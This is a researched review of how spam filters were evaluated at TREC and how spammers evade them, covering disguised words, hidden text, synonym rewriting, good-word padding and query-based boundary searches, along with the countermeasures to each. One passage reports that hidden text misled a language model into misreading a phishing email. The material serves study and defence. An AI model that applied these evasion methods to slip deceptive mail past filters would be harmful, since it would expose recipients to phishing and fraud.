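The best of the filters Cormack entered in 2007 blocked 73 of 25,220 legitimate messages and missed 35 of 50,199 spam messages, according to *wat*, NIST's results sheet for his filters.

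- Ham misclassification rate: 73 / 25,220 = 0.29 percent.
- Spam misclassification rate: 35 / 50,199 = 0.07 percent.
- Odds of an error: 73 / 25,147 = 0.0029 for ham, and 35 / 50,164 = 0.0007 for spam.
- Logistic average: √(0.0029 × 0.0007) = 0.0014. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.14 percent.

The logistic average changes little when someone moves the threshold, because one kind of error usually becomes rarer as the other becomes more common. But it weights the two errors equally, so a filter with the two rates swapped would have the same average, even though most users would prefer that filter.

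The other main measure is the area above the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is calculated from the filter's scores. The curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of ham blocked at every threshold. The area above it equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam scores lower than a randomly chosen ham. Suppose three hams score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and three spams score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order, the ham at 0.7 and the spam at 0.4, so the area is 1/9, or 11 percent. For Cormack's filter, the area was 0.0055 percent, or about 70,000 of 1.27 billion pairs.

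This area covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. In 2005 a bug made an IBM filter fail on all messages larger than 100 kilobytes. The filter ranked 22nd by area, but fourth when the organizers compared how much spam each filter missed at a threshold that blocked 0.1 percent of ham.

Small error rates are also hard to measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for Cormack's 0.0055 percent runs from 0.0019 to 0.0155 percent. NIST estimated that another of his filters would miss 3.94 percent of spam if it blocked only one ham in 10,000, with an interval from 0.28 to 37.3 percent. In this collection, one in 10,000 means two or three messages, so even 25,000 hams are too few to check a claim that a filter almost never blocks legitimate mail. In a test with 500 hams, a filter that blocks one in a thousand has a 61 percent chance of blocking none of them.

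### Which filters did best

Before TREC, Cormack and Lynam had replayed X's mail to eleven versions of six open-source filters for *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. They found that filters could remove 98 percent of spam while losing 0.1 percent of ham. SpamAssassin's area above the ROC curve was 0.80 percent with only its hand-written rules, 0.15 percent with only its learning component, and 0.06 percent with both.

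A filter based on data compression, by Bratko and Bogdan Filipič of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, did surprisingly well in 2005. A compression program predicts each character from the ones before it, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits it needs. Bratko and Filipič built one model from all the earlier spam and another from all the earlier ham, then checked which could store a new message in fewer bits. Each bit saved doubles the odds that the message belongs to that model's class. The method needs no rules for splitting text into tokens. Over all the mail its area was 0.051 percent, against 0.115 for the best filter from any other group. On X's mail, however, Bogofilter did better, with 0.045 against 0.069 for the compression filter.

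Then Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, showed that a very simple linear classifier could nearly match it. Their filter used logistic regression, which turns the sum of the weights into a probability p that the message is spam. After each message, it adjusts the weight of every word present:

new weight = old weight + r × (y − p)

Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and r is a small number that sets how fast the filter learns. The weights hardly change if the filter was already confident and right. Unlike Naive Bayes, which counts each word separately, this method divides the weight between two words that always occur together. On the Enron messages, the filter would have ranked second in 2005 by area and first by the share of errors at the 0.1 percent setting.

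The top filter in 2006 was Fidelis Assis's OSBF-Lua, which counted pairs of nearby words and trained repeatedly on messages that were difficult for it to classify. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* lists its area over all the mail as 0.030 percent, followed by 0.037 percent for a filter from Tufts University and 0.049 percent for the compression filter.

By 2007 the best filters used every string of four consecutive characters as a feature. David Sculley and Gabriel Wachman of Tufts entered a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between spam and ham, and saved time by accepting an approximate solution. Cormack, in *University of Waterloo Participation in the TREC 2007 Spam Track*, combined a compression model with logistic regression, which took about 100 lines of code. Cormack's filter came first on the public mail. Sculley and Wachman's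 came first on X's mail, with an area of 0.004 percent to Cormack's 0.008. Cormack, who was also running the track, considered the differences too small to matter.

This table gives the area above the ROC curve, in percent, for the three public English collections, using figures from Cormack's review. Some of the filters are newer than the collections, so their developers could test them on these messages during development.

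| Method | TREC 2005 | TREC 2006 | TREC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.048 | – | – |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.022 | – | – |
| Compression (2005 winner) | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| OSBF-Lua (2006 winner) | 0.019 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine on four-character strings | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Logistic regression on four-character strings | 0.012 | – | 0.006 |
| Compression plus logistic regression | – | – | 0.006 |

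Lynam (2009) argued in a doctoral thesis that good measurement had led to better filters. The 2007 column is the fairest evidence for progress because it compares old and new methods on fresh mail. The area fell by almost half between the 2005 winner and the best filters of 2007. Combining filters helped even more. In *On-line Spam Filter Fusion*, Lynam and Cormack pooled the verdicts and scores of all 53 filters from 2005 and got an area less than half that of the best single filter.

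The disguised spam in the Enron collection may have made the test too easy. Cormack and Lynam had expected this public collection to give very different results from the private ones, and it did not. The 2005 winner did do better on the Enron mixture, with an area of 0.019 percent, compared with 0.069 to 0.285 percent on the private mail. Part of that gap may come from size, because the hardest mailbox contained only 775 spams to learn from. Mixed sources also cannot be the only reason for the low error rates, because most methods did even better on the 2007 public collection, which held all the mail sent to a single server.

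### Users who don't correct the filter

Real users read their mail in batches and report few mistakes, so in 2006 the organizers delayed the correct labels by 500 to 1,000 messages on average. With the delay, OSBF-Lua's area rose from 0.030 to 0.191 percent, and the Tufts filter overtook it with 0.108 percent.

*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) described three tests in which filters received fewer labels. In the first, the filter received labels for the first 10,000 messages and none afterwards. In the second, it received labels only for the mail of some recipients. In the third, it could request labels for a limited number of messages that it selected. The table shows how Cormack's filters performed on the same 75,419 messages. The last row is for logistic regression alone, which had an area of 0.0057 percent when it received every label.

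| Labels the filter received | Ham blocked | Spam missed | Area above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | 73 | 35 | 0.0055% |
| First 10,000 messages only | 147 | 42 | 0.0086% |
| Some recipients only | 131 | 845 | 0.0516% |
| A limited number, chosen by the filter | 73 | 44 | 0.0145% |

When the filter received no labels after the first 10,000, it blocked twice as many legitimate messages. When it learned from only some of the recipients, it missed 24 times as many spam messages. This makes it risky for someone who runs a filter on a server to rely on the few users who report mistakes. Asking users to label the messages that are hardest for the filter to classify takes them little time and works almost as well as labeling everything.

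### What recorded mail leaves out

The main objection to all these tests is that recorded spam cannot change in response to the filter, as real spam does.

Cormack responds that every experiment makes simplifying assumptions, and that rejecting all experiments that do would leave researchers with only testimonials and their own uncontrolled observations. He thinks they should identify each assumption and test experimentally how much it matters. Live tests are more realistic, but they cost more, are less precise, and cannot be repeated on the same mail.

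TREC tested two assumptions, by varying the feedback and by comparing public with private mail. It did not test assumptions about how spammers respond, and Cormack acknowledges that their responses are especially hard to study because the researcher sees only what reaches the recipient.

The objection is weaker against tests of filters already in wide use. The spam in X's mailbox came from people trying to get past the filters of the day, so it includes their responses to those filters. Cormack also collected X's mail three times. The 2005 winner's method had an area of 0.08 percent on the mail from 2003 and 2004, the same on mail from two years later, and 0.023 percent on the 2007 collection. After the second round, Cormack concluded that "spammers have not defeated filters". One person's mail is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Bogofilter's area on it rose from 0.05 to 0.09 percent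 between the first two collections.

The objection is much stronger for a new method. Few spammers in 2005 had any reason to write messages that would get past a compression filter, so the recordings could not show how well one would work if millions of people used it. A replay can fairly compare filters on current spam, but it can overstate how well an unfamiliar filter would work once spammers adapted to it.

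The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) tried a live test in 2007. The organizers sent the same mail to every filter as it arrived and let the filters consult blocklists and other network services. Technical problems cut the test short and kept some filters from working properly, and the organizers had not officially released the results when Cormack finished his review. Even without these problems, the test would not have fully answered the objection, because spammers could not respond to any particular filter when all of them received copies of the same mail.

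## Recognizing words that have been disguised

Graham-Cumming (2003) presented *The Spammer's Compendium* at the MIT conference in January 2003. It described eleven tricks for getting past filters, which he had found while reading spam to improve his own filter, POPFile. He kept adding to the list on a website, and it had grown to 55 tricks by August 2006, according to his article *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006).

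*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2004 paper by Greg Wittel and Felix Wu, sorts tricks for evading spam filters into groups. Two of the groups keep evidence of spam out of a message's score, and the others mostly add innocent words. Tokenization attacks break up a telltale word so that the filter never extracts it as one token. Encoding attacks write the word in other characters, such as digits that look like letters, or in numeric codes that the mail program turns back into letters.

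The table shows several disguises for "mortgage". The simple filter in the last column splits the message's source into tokens at every character that isn't a letter or digit.

| Trick | What the source says | What the reader sees | Tokens extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `mortgage` | mortgage | mortgage |
| Spaces | `m o r t g a g e` | m o r t g a g e | m, o, r, t, g, a, g, e |
| HTML comment | `mort<!-- xe64 -->gage` | mortgage | mort, xe64, gage |
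| Empty HTML tag | `mort<b></b>gage` | mortgage | mort, b, b, gage |
| Text of size zero | `mort<span style="font-size:0">puppy</span>gage` | mortgage | mort, span, style, font, size, 0, puppy, span, gage |
| Look-alike characters | `m0rtg4ge` | m0rtg4ge | m0rtg4ge |
| Numeric code for a letter | `&#109;ortgage` | mortgage | 109, ortgage |

DShield's *Strange phishing/spam e-mails* reported that some spammers also wrote words backwards and added an invisible character that reverses the text on screen, so that readers see it in the normal order. The filter then extracts "egagtrom" instead of "mortgage".

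Spammers' most elaborate trick of 2003 was to cut the text into vertical strips. In one advertisement for diplomas, each strip was a column of an HTML table, so the source contained the beginning of every line, then the next few letters of every line, and so on. "Diplomas" was split into "D", "ipl", "oma" and "s" in four different places, and the word appeared whole only when the mail program displayed the table. Another spammer put the whole message inside a JavaScript program that wrote out the text when the recipient opened the email, a method POPFile could not yet handle well.

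*Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) examined 28 million spams that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80 percent used a trick of some kind, such as hidden innocent words. But the share without tricks was growing, and Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realized that tricks made their mail easier to spot.

### When a disguise gives the spammer away

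In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) gave figures for his earlier claim that a disguised word is stronger evidence of spam than the original. In his filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, so the disguise raised the odds of spam from about 65 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. He noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate email was about spam and mentioned Viagra.

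Breaking up words did not help spammers either. There are only 26 letters, so a filter quickly learns how strongly each one indicates spam when it stands alone. A lone S in the subject line, for example, had a spam probability of 0.9427.

Look-alike characters give spammers many more ways to disguise a word. If each of the eight letters in "mortgage" can take four forms, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 spellings, without counting inserted punctuation. Graham acknowledged that a disguise could work if the spammer was the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message, but he thought this was unlikely.

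The chance that a filter will recognize a disguised word depends on how many spellings are in circulation. Suppose a user has received 200 mortgage spams, each with a spelling picked at random. Graham's 2002 recipe ignores a token found only in spam until its fifth occurrence. If spammers use 10 spellings, the next one will almost certainly have appeared often enough to count. With 100 spellings the chance is about 5 percent, and with 1,000 it is about two in a million. A spelling that has not appeared often enough is treated as too close to neutral to affect the message's score. Robinson's formula uses a token after a single occurrence, but with 1,000 spellings the next one would still be new to the filter about 82 percent of the time.

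In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng (2005) argued that no ordinary learning method would encounter all the variants of a disguised word in a reasonable time. A filter that pools mail from many users encounters more of them. If a word in mortgage spam has 1,000 spellings, a filter that has received 20,000 of these messages instead of 200 will have encountered each spelling about 20 times on average.

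Even a completely new spelling hides only one word. Most of the spam Graham received had enough other strong tokens, many of them in the headers and links, to leave the score unchanged. His filter still caught over 99.7 percent of spam in August 2003.

### Reading what the recipient sees

Graham-Cumming's main lesson was that a filter should ignore whatever the recipient can't see. POPFile removed HTML comments and rejoined the pieces of a word. It also merged letters separated by the same character, so that "M O R T G A G E" became "mortgage". He expected filters to need a rendering engine, the software that turns HTML into a visible page. Graham ignored only comments and let other meaningless tags split words. He reported in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that this worked fine because the broken pieces soon got high spam probabilities.

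Rendering is hard because the filter has to copy the mail program's quirks. Internet Explorer, for example, treated any character in a color code that was not a hexadecimal digit as zero, so `#zFtygn` produced the same color as `#0F0000`. A filter without this rule could not determine whether text was the same color as its background.

Cleaning up a message can also destroy evidence. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 3139*, a user proposed giving the learning component only the visible text. Loren Wilton replied in 2005 that the hidden text had proved a very good indicator of spam. Restoring disguised words has the same drawback. With Graham's numbers, changing "V1agra" back to "Viagra" would lower the odds of spam from 5,000:1 to 65:1. A filter can avoid this by counting the restored word and adding a separate token that records the disguise. SpamAssassin already had a rule that looked for words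 interrupted by HTML.

### Inexact matching

A filter can count short strings of characters instead of whole words, as the best filters of 2007 did. "Mortgage" contains five strings of four characters: mort, ortg, rtga, tgag and gage. "M0rtgage" still contains the last three. "M0rtg4ge" contains none of them, so two well-placed changes defeat this method until the filter learns the new strings.

Another approach is to compare each unknown word with a list of known ones and count how many characters differ. "M0rtg4ge" is two substitutions away from "mortgage". Short words can cause false matches, since "six" is only one letter away from "sex". The program in *WordAdjust* (Sørensen and Larsen, 2008) used inexact matching to correct misspelled, scrambled and look-alike words before passing the message to SpamAssassin.

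Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng used more information about how spammers write. Their hidden Markov model treats the intended letters as a hidden sequence that produces the visible characters. It follows the spelling of words in a 45,475-word dictionary, and at each step it can do one of three things:

- move to the next letter and produce a character, which may be a look-alike
- stay at the same letter and produce an extra character
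- skip a letter without producing anything.

To read "m0rt*gge" as "mortgage", the model produces "0" for "o", stays at "t" to produce the asterisk, and skips the "a". From the many possible readings, the program chooses the words x that maximize P(x) × P(o | x), where o is the text received. P(x) reflects how common the words are in ordinary email, and P(o | x) reflects how likely a spammer is to write them that way. The model estimates P(o | x) partly from whether two characters look or sound alike, so it can handle substitutions absent from its 160 lines of training text.

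Lee and Ng's model restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8 percent, in 606 new lines of spam. It also restored 59 of 60 variants of "viagra", misreading only "viaverga", as "via verge". It garbled some sentences, turning a disguised "we can guarantee" into "the cuban guarantee". Lee and Ng did not test how much more spam a filter would catch once the words were restored. The model was also slow, processing 240 characters a second, so a message of 2,400 characters took ten seconds. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, Lee, Jeong and Choi later reduced the number of states in the model to make it more practical.

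Lee and Ng tried to detect whether a line contained a disguise without deciphering it, using features such as the number of words missing from the dictionary. This method classified only 70 percent of lines correctly, while a modified version of their hidden Markov model reached 84 percent. Deliberate disguises are hard to recognize by their general appearance because ham also contains misspellings, unusual links and smileys.

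### Letting the filter choose its separators

By 2008 the spam filter developer Jonathan Zdziarski thought that nearly every recent attack exploited the parser, the part of a filter that splits messages into tokens. The rest of the filter learned from mail, but the parser followed fixed rules that were the same in every copy, so spammers could find its weaknesses by trial and error. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), he proposed letting the parser learn its own rules.

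His method gives each character a score for how often it appears in useful tokens, those with a spam probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. The characters with the lowest scores become separators. In his example, FICKLE (0.02), FOX (0.03) and LEFT (0.97) are useful, while THE (0.55) and HUGE (0.80) are not. F occurs only in useful tokens, so the parser keeps it. H and U occur only in useless ones, so the parser splits the next message at those letters, as well as at E and the space.

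The resulting tokens look odd, but some stay the same when a word is disguised. One, "igh", is left over from "High", "H-IGH" and a version that builds the H out of punctuation marks. It had occurred 105 times in spam and twice in legitimate mail. Zdziarski gave examples like this but no error rates, so it is unclear whether the method improved filtering overall. Changing the separators also creates new tokens, which the filter has to learn from scratch.

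### Synonyms instead of disguises

A spammer can avoid all these repairs by using different words. Graham thought rewriting was the only way to remove bad tokens that was likely to work, but that spammers' software couldn't do it because "it would take AI". *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) automated the rewriting with a thesaurus.

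Their program looked up each word's spam probability in a copy of SpamAssassin trained on about 30,000 messages. If the probability exceeded 60 percent, it searched the WordNet database for synonyms and chose the one with the lowest probability. In one version, it also put look-alike characters into words that had a probability above 95 percent and no good synonym. The researchers applied this to 100 spams from May 2007, after removing the formatting and all headers except the subject line. The table shows how many of the 100 each filter missed.

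| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Synonyms and look-alike characters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

DSPAM, which relied mostly on word statistics, missed more than twice as many messages. The share of messages to which SpamAssassin's learning component gave its highest spam score also fell, from 30 to 2 percent. But SpamAssassin still caught most of the messages, often because they contained links to websites on its blocklists. The look-alike characters had very little additional effect.

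The thesaurus had no synonym for 23 percent of the words, including brand names such as Viagra. It also gave "locomote" for "go", and turned "weight loss" into "weight passing". The researchers had switched off SpamAssassin's learning, so the test did not show how long the synonyms would keep working once users reported the messages. Picking synonyms at random would slow the filter's learning, since an average message had 992 possible versions.

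### Gmail's text encoder and hidden text since 2023

In November 2023, Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam filter had begun using RETVec, a program that turns words into numbers for a neural network. Many such programs rely on a fixed vocabulary of words or word pieces, which a misspelling can defeat. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program instead converts each of a word's first 16 characters into 24 binary digits. A small neural network then turns the digits for the whole word into a list of 256 numbers. During training, this network received pairs of versions of the same word, most with random typing errors, and learned to give both versions similar lists. "M0rtgage" should therefore get a list similar to that of "mortgage", even if the filter has never encountered it.

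Google said RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent and reduced false positives by 19.4 percent. The RETVec paper explains a similar figure more clearly. In an internal test that allowed 0.80 percent false positives, RETVec caught 38 percent of the spam that the old model missed, which raised the share of all spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points. This implies the old model missed about 1.3 percent of spam and the new one about 0.8 percent.

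Disguises can still work against RETVec. In a test on news articles, programs that altered characters to change a classifier's answer succeeded 44.8 percent of the time against RETVec, compared with 71.3 percent against SentencePiece, the word-piece method that Google's spam model had used. RETVec performed worst on words with missing letters.

Spammers also continue to hide text between letters. An email that showed the name WELLS FARGO had "WEqcvuilLLS FAroyawdRGO" in its source, according to iHLS's *How Hackers Use Hidden Text in Emails to Bypass Security Filters*. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by the security research group Cisco Talos, describes emails with invisible zero-width characters between the letters of a brand name. In another email, hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection, although the visible text was English.

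Hidden text can also mislead a language model that reads an email's source. Cisco Talos gave a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which identified the message as a request for the recipient to act. After Cisco Talos added hidden text, the model identified it as a message about scheduling a meeting. The demonstration used only one email, so it does not show how often the trick works against filters in use.

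In July 2026, Barracuda reported in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) that it had detected more than a million phishing emails with hidden text since April. The company said senders were increasingly using the technique against filters built on language models. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes one version that put zero-size text inside the word "password". Barracuda sells email filtering and counted messages it detected, so the total does not show how many got past other filters.

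Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before any filter or language model processes the message, much as Graham-Cumming did in 2003. Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email. But legitimate senders also hide tracking images and include alternative layouts for phones and computers, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block many newsletters.

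## Catching spam padded with innocent words

A spammer can leave telltale words undisguised and add others that a filter counts as evidence of ham. Word salad is a jumble of random or unconnected words, which spammers add with or without knowing which ones help. In a good-word attack, the spammer picks words typical of ham.

### How innocent words cancel telltale ones

In Graham's 2002 formula, a token with the maximum spam probability of 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99, and an innocent token with the minimum of 0.01 divides them by 99, so the two cancel out. A message with five of each has a spam probability of 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. A sixth innocent token lowers the probability to 0.01.

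Weaker words have much less effect. A token at 0.2 divides the odds by 4, so it takes four of them to outweigh one token at 0.99, and a token at 0.5 changes nothing. The formula also uses only fifteen tokens, and weak words drop out when a message has enough strong ones. One ordinary spam in Graham's essay had more than fifteen tokens at 0.99, and his program used the first fifteen it came to, so innocent words at the end of that message would have had no effect.

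In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) concluded that padding would fail. A neutral word like "onion" can't offset "viagra", however often it appears. Strongly innocent words, such as friends' names and job vocabulary, differ from person to person, and he thought spammers had no way to discover them. His argument also assumes that few words are strongly innocent for nearly everybody. Researchers soon tested both assumptions.

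By August 2003, Graham was already receiving spam padded with random dictionary words or long passages from books and news articles. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, so they counted as roughly neutral. The passages resembled neither spam nor his usual mail. Random sender names such as Krystal and Louella even helped his filter, because none of the many strangers who sent him real mail had those names.

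Some padded spam still got through. Malayter's *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters* (November 2003) discussed a spam message with random words in almost white text. He wrote that links and headers usually let filters catch such messages, but apparently not this one.

### Ten thousand messages to one person

Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on his own filter, POPFile, and presented them at the MIT conference in January 2004. He later summarized the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04 percent of the modified messages got through.

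For the active attack, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote picture with an address unique to that message, so the sender's server could record when a mail program displayed it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second statistical filter on the random words it contained. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam past that user's filter.

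The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. Neither word was evidence of ham in Peters' own mail, so a spammer would have to repeat the search for each recipient. Even at $30 per million messages, sending 10,000 test messages to each of a million people would cost $300,000, or $20,000 per response at Graham's rate of fifteen responses per million people.

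Spammers had easier ways to find personal words. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming reported collecting uncommon words from web pages near his email address and finding that about 40 percent of them were pure evidence of ham. This worked less well than the web bug, but a program that was already collecting addresses could do it automatically. Peters had also seen a few spams that posed as replies to messages their victims had posted on public mailing lists. They quoted the whole original message, so they contained a lot of the recipient's own vocabulary. He thought people would open such a message and then be too annoyed to buy anything.

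Spammers could therefore learn some of a person's innocent words, contrary to Graham's claim, but only by treating each recipient separately, which removes much of the advantage of bulk mail.

### Common words against two filters

Greg Wittel and Felix Wu tested whether a single list could work for many people. They started with a one-sentence spam that offered a program for removing spyware and included a link. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, made 1,000 versions for each length, and ran them through SpamBayes and CRM114. Half the experiment used random dictionary words, and the other half used common English words from a list with the spammy ones removed.

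CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even raised the typical spam score it gave. Wittel and Wu suggested that the padding happened to contain sequences of words that CRM114 associated with spam. SpamBayes did much worse. The table shows how it classified each set of 1,000 versions.

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
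| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

With 100 common words added, 943 of the 1,000 versions reached the inbox. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 words were enough, but SpamBayes marked nearly all of those versions as unsure. Training the filter on the original spam helped only a little, as it still classified 735 of the versions with 100 common words as legitimate mail.

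SpamBayes users and developers doubted these results. In the thread *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message lacked the Received lines and almost all the other headers that real spam carries. Meyer (2004) objected that the training ham and spam came from different collections.

Meyer then ran the experiment himself. When he trained SpamBayes on public mail like Wittel and Wu's, it classified 781 of 1,000 versions with 100 added common words as ham, although it had classified the original message with less confidence too. When he trained it on his own mail, it classified no padded versions as ham, even with 400 added words. With 100 words, it marked 505 as spam and 495 as unsure.

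He used the same test message both times, so the missing headers cannot explain the difference, but the training mail can. Much of the public ham came from mailing lists, and a filter trained on it may have learned to treat ordinary English prose as a sign of ham. In Epler's (2004) SpamBayes data, most of the 100 most common English words had occurred more often in spam than in ham, though he didn't adjust for how much spam and ham he had trained on. Full headers would probably have helped SpamBayes as well, but nobody in the discussion measured by how much.

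### Half a million Hotmail messages

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reported a larger test, using mail that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, had labeled as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used nearly 290,000 features, including many from the headers, so the main objection to Wittel and Wu's test does not apply here.

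One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which in this case is the same as logistic regression, the method that later did well on the TREC collections. Both are linear classifiers, but naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together. When both filters blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages.

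Lowd and Meek set the false positive rate this high partly because volunteers had mislabeled some messages. They briefly tried 5 percent, which made the filters easier to attack. Most operators want a far lower rate, so their filters might be even easier to evade.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1 percent of the amount needed to get it through, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter.

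They tried three ways of choosing words without feedback:

- random words from a dictionary
- the most frequent words in news articles, written English, spoken English or Usenet discussions
- words that were frequent in one of those four sources but rare in a public archive of recent spam.

| Word list | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number is enough | No number is enough |
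| Frequent words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent in English, rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Random dictionary words made spam easier to catch. Adding 132 of them was enough to double the margin by which the median blocked spam's naive Bayes score exceeded the threshold. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it contained random words. Ordinary messages use a fairly small vocabulary, so an unusual word in a filter's training data was more likely to have come from spam. Graham had found random words roughly neutral in 2003, but spammers kept using them, and filters learned to treat them as a sign of spam.

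This may also explain why dictionary words worked against SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test but failed against POPFile and the Hotmail filters. Pitt wondered how many of the 3,000 training spams in that test already contained random words. If few did, SpamBayes had little chance to learn that such words were suspicious.

The best lists needed only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, but a passive attacker, who gets no feedback from the filter, would not know which list to choose. The list based on news articles was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it needed 735 words. The Usenet list was the best against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes. The list based on spoken English was a safer choice, needing 159 words against naive Bayes and 256 against maximum entropy.

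### Searching along the boundary

A spammer who can see which messages get through a filter can test which words help instead of guessing. Adding a word to a spam and checking whether it gets through rarely works, because most spam scores so far above the threshold that one word makes no difference. Lowd and Meek solved this by finding a message close enough to the threshold that a single word could change the verdict.

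The search starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and a spam that it blocks. The attacker removes the words of the legitimate message one at a time, then adds words from the spam one at a time, and sends each version to the filter. Eventually the filter blocks a version that differs by one word from the version before it, so the two lie on either side of the boundary.

The invented filter from the start of this account shows how this works. It gives "click" a weight of 1.5, "free" 1.0, "mortgage" 2.0 and "meeting" −2.5, and its threshold is 3. Suppose it also gives "agenda" −1.0. The attacker starts with a message containing only "meeting", removes that word, and adds "click" (score 1.5, accepted) and then "mortgage" (3.5, blocked). The blocked message is 0.5 above the threshold. Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 2.5 and the filter accepts the message, so the attacker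 knows that "agenda" is a good word. Adding "agenda" to the original loan offer would have lowered its score from 4.5 to 3.5, and the filter would still have blocked it, so the attacker would have seen no change.

In what Lowd and Meek call the First-N attack, the attacker adds dictionary words one at a time to the barely blocked message until he has found enough words that get it through. In the Best-N attack, he also looks for the strongest words by first adding a spammy word to the barely blocked message, then trying each good word on the result. With "free" added, the example message scores 4.5. "Agenda" can no longer get it through, but "meeting" can, so "meeting" must be the stronger word. Repeating this with different spammy words gradually separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

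The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in parentheses.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The search can fail if the two messages on either side of the boundary differ by a very strong word, because then few other words are strong enough to change the verdict. The attacker can then start again with different messages. In a separate paper, Lowd and Meek studied how many queries such searches need in general.

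### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail than the naive Bayes filter, but adding nine well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past it. It was vulnerable because of how it distributed its weights. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters, but the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and only −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. Adding that one word could provide nearly two-thirds of the score reduction needed to get a spam message past the maximum entropy filter.

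A word that almost never appears in spam is excellent evidence that a message is legitimate, so giving it a large weight helps a filter until spammers start adding the word. Passive attackers, who guessed which words to add, mostly missed these heavily weighted words. The maximum entropy filter therefore held up slightly better against guessing but much worse against attackers who searched for such words.

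Lowd and Meek tested this explanation by training another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to help further but also to cause more mistakes on ordinary mail.

### One word, a thousand times

Spammers could exploit a weakness in POPFile without any feedback. SpamBayes and many other filters count each word once per message, but POPFile counted every repetition, and it used all the tokens instead of only the most extreme ones. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a real pharmacy spam.

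In the test user's mail, the word "one" was almost neutral, with a spam probability of 0.464, so each occurrence multiplied the odds of spam by 0.464/0.536, or about 0.87. The original message's odds of being spam were about 5,800 to 1. Sixty-one repetitions would have brought them below even, and a thousand lowered the probability of spam to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming checked common English words against the data of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50 and 80 percent leaned toward ham. They estimated that a word picked at random from the list would get a spam through about that often. POPFile users normally reported that fewer than 1 percent of their spams got through. Repetition could make up for a word's weakness, so the word did not have to be strongly innocent for everybody, contrary to what Graham had assumed.

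The attack was also easy to stop. A filter can limit how many times it counts a word in one message, or ignore words that are close to neutral.

### Recognizing the padding

Graham had suggested in 2003 that filters might have to recognize padding and leave it out of the score. If a message contained both very spammy and very innocent words, a filter could check whether the spammy ones were all close together. It could also estimate whether the text was grammatical, which would expose a list of random words.

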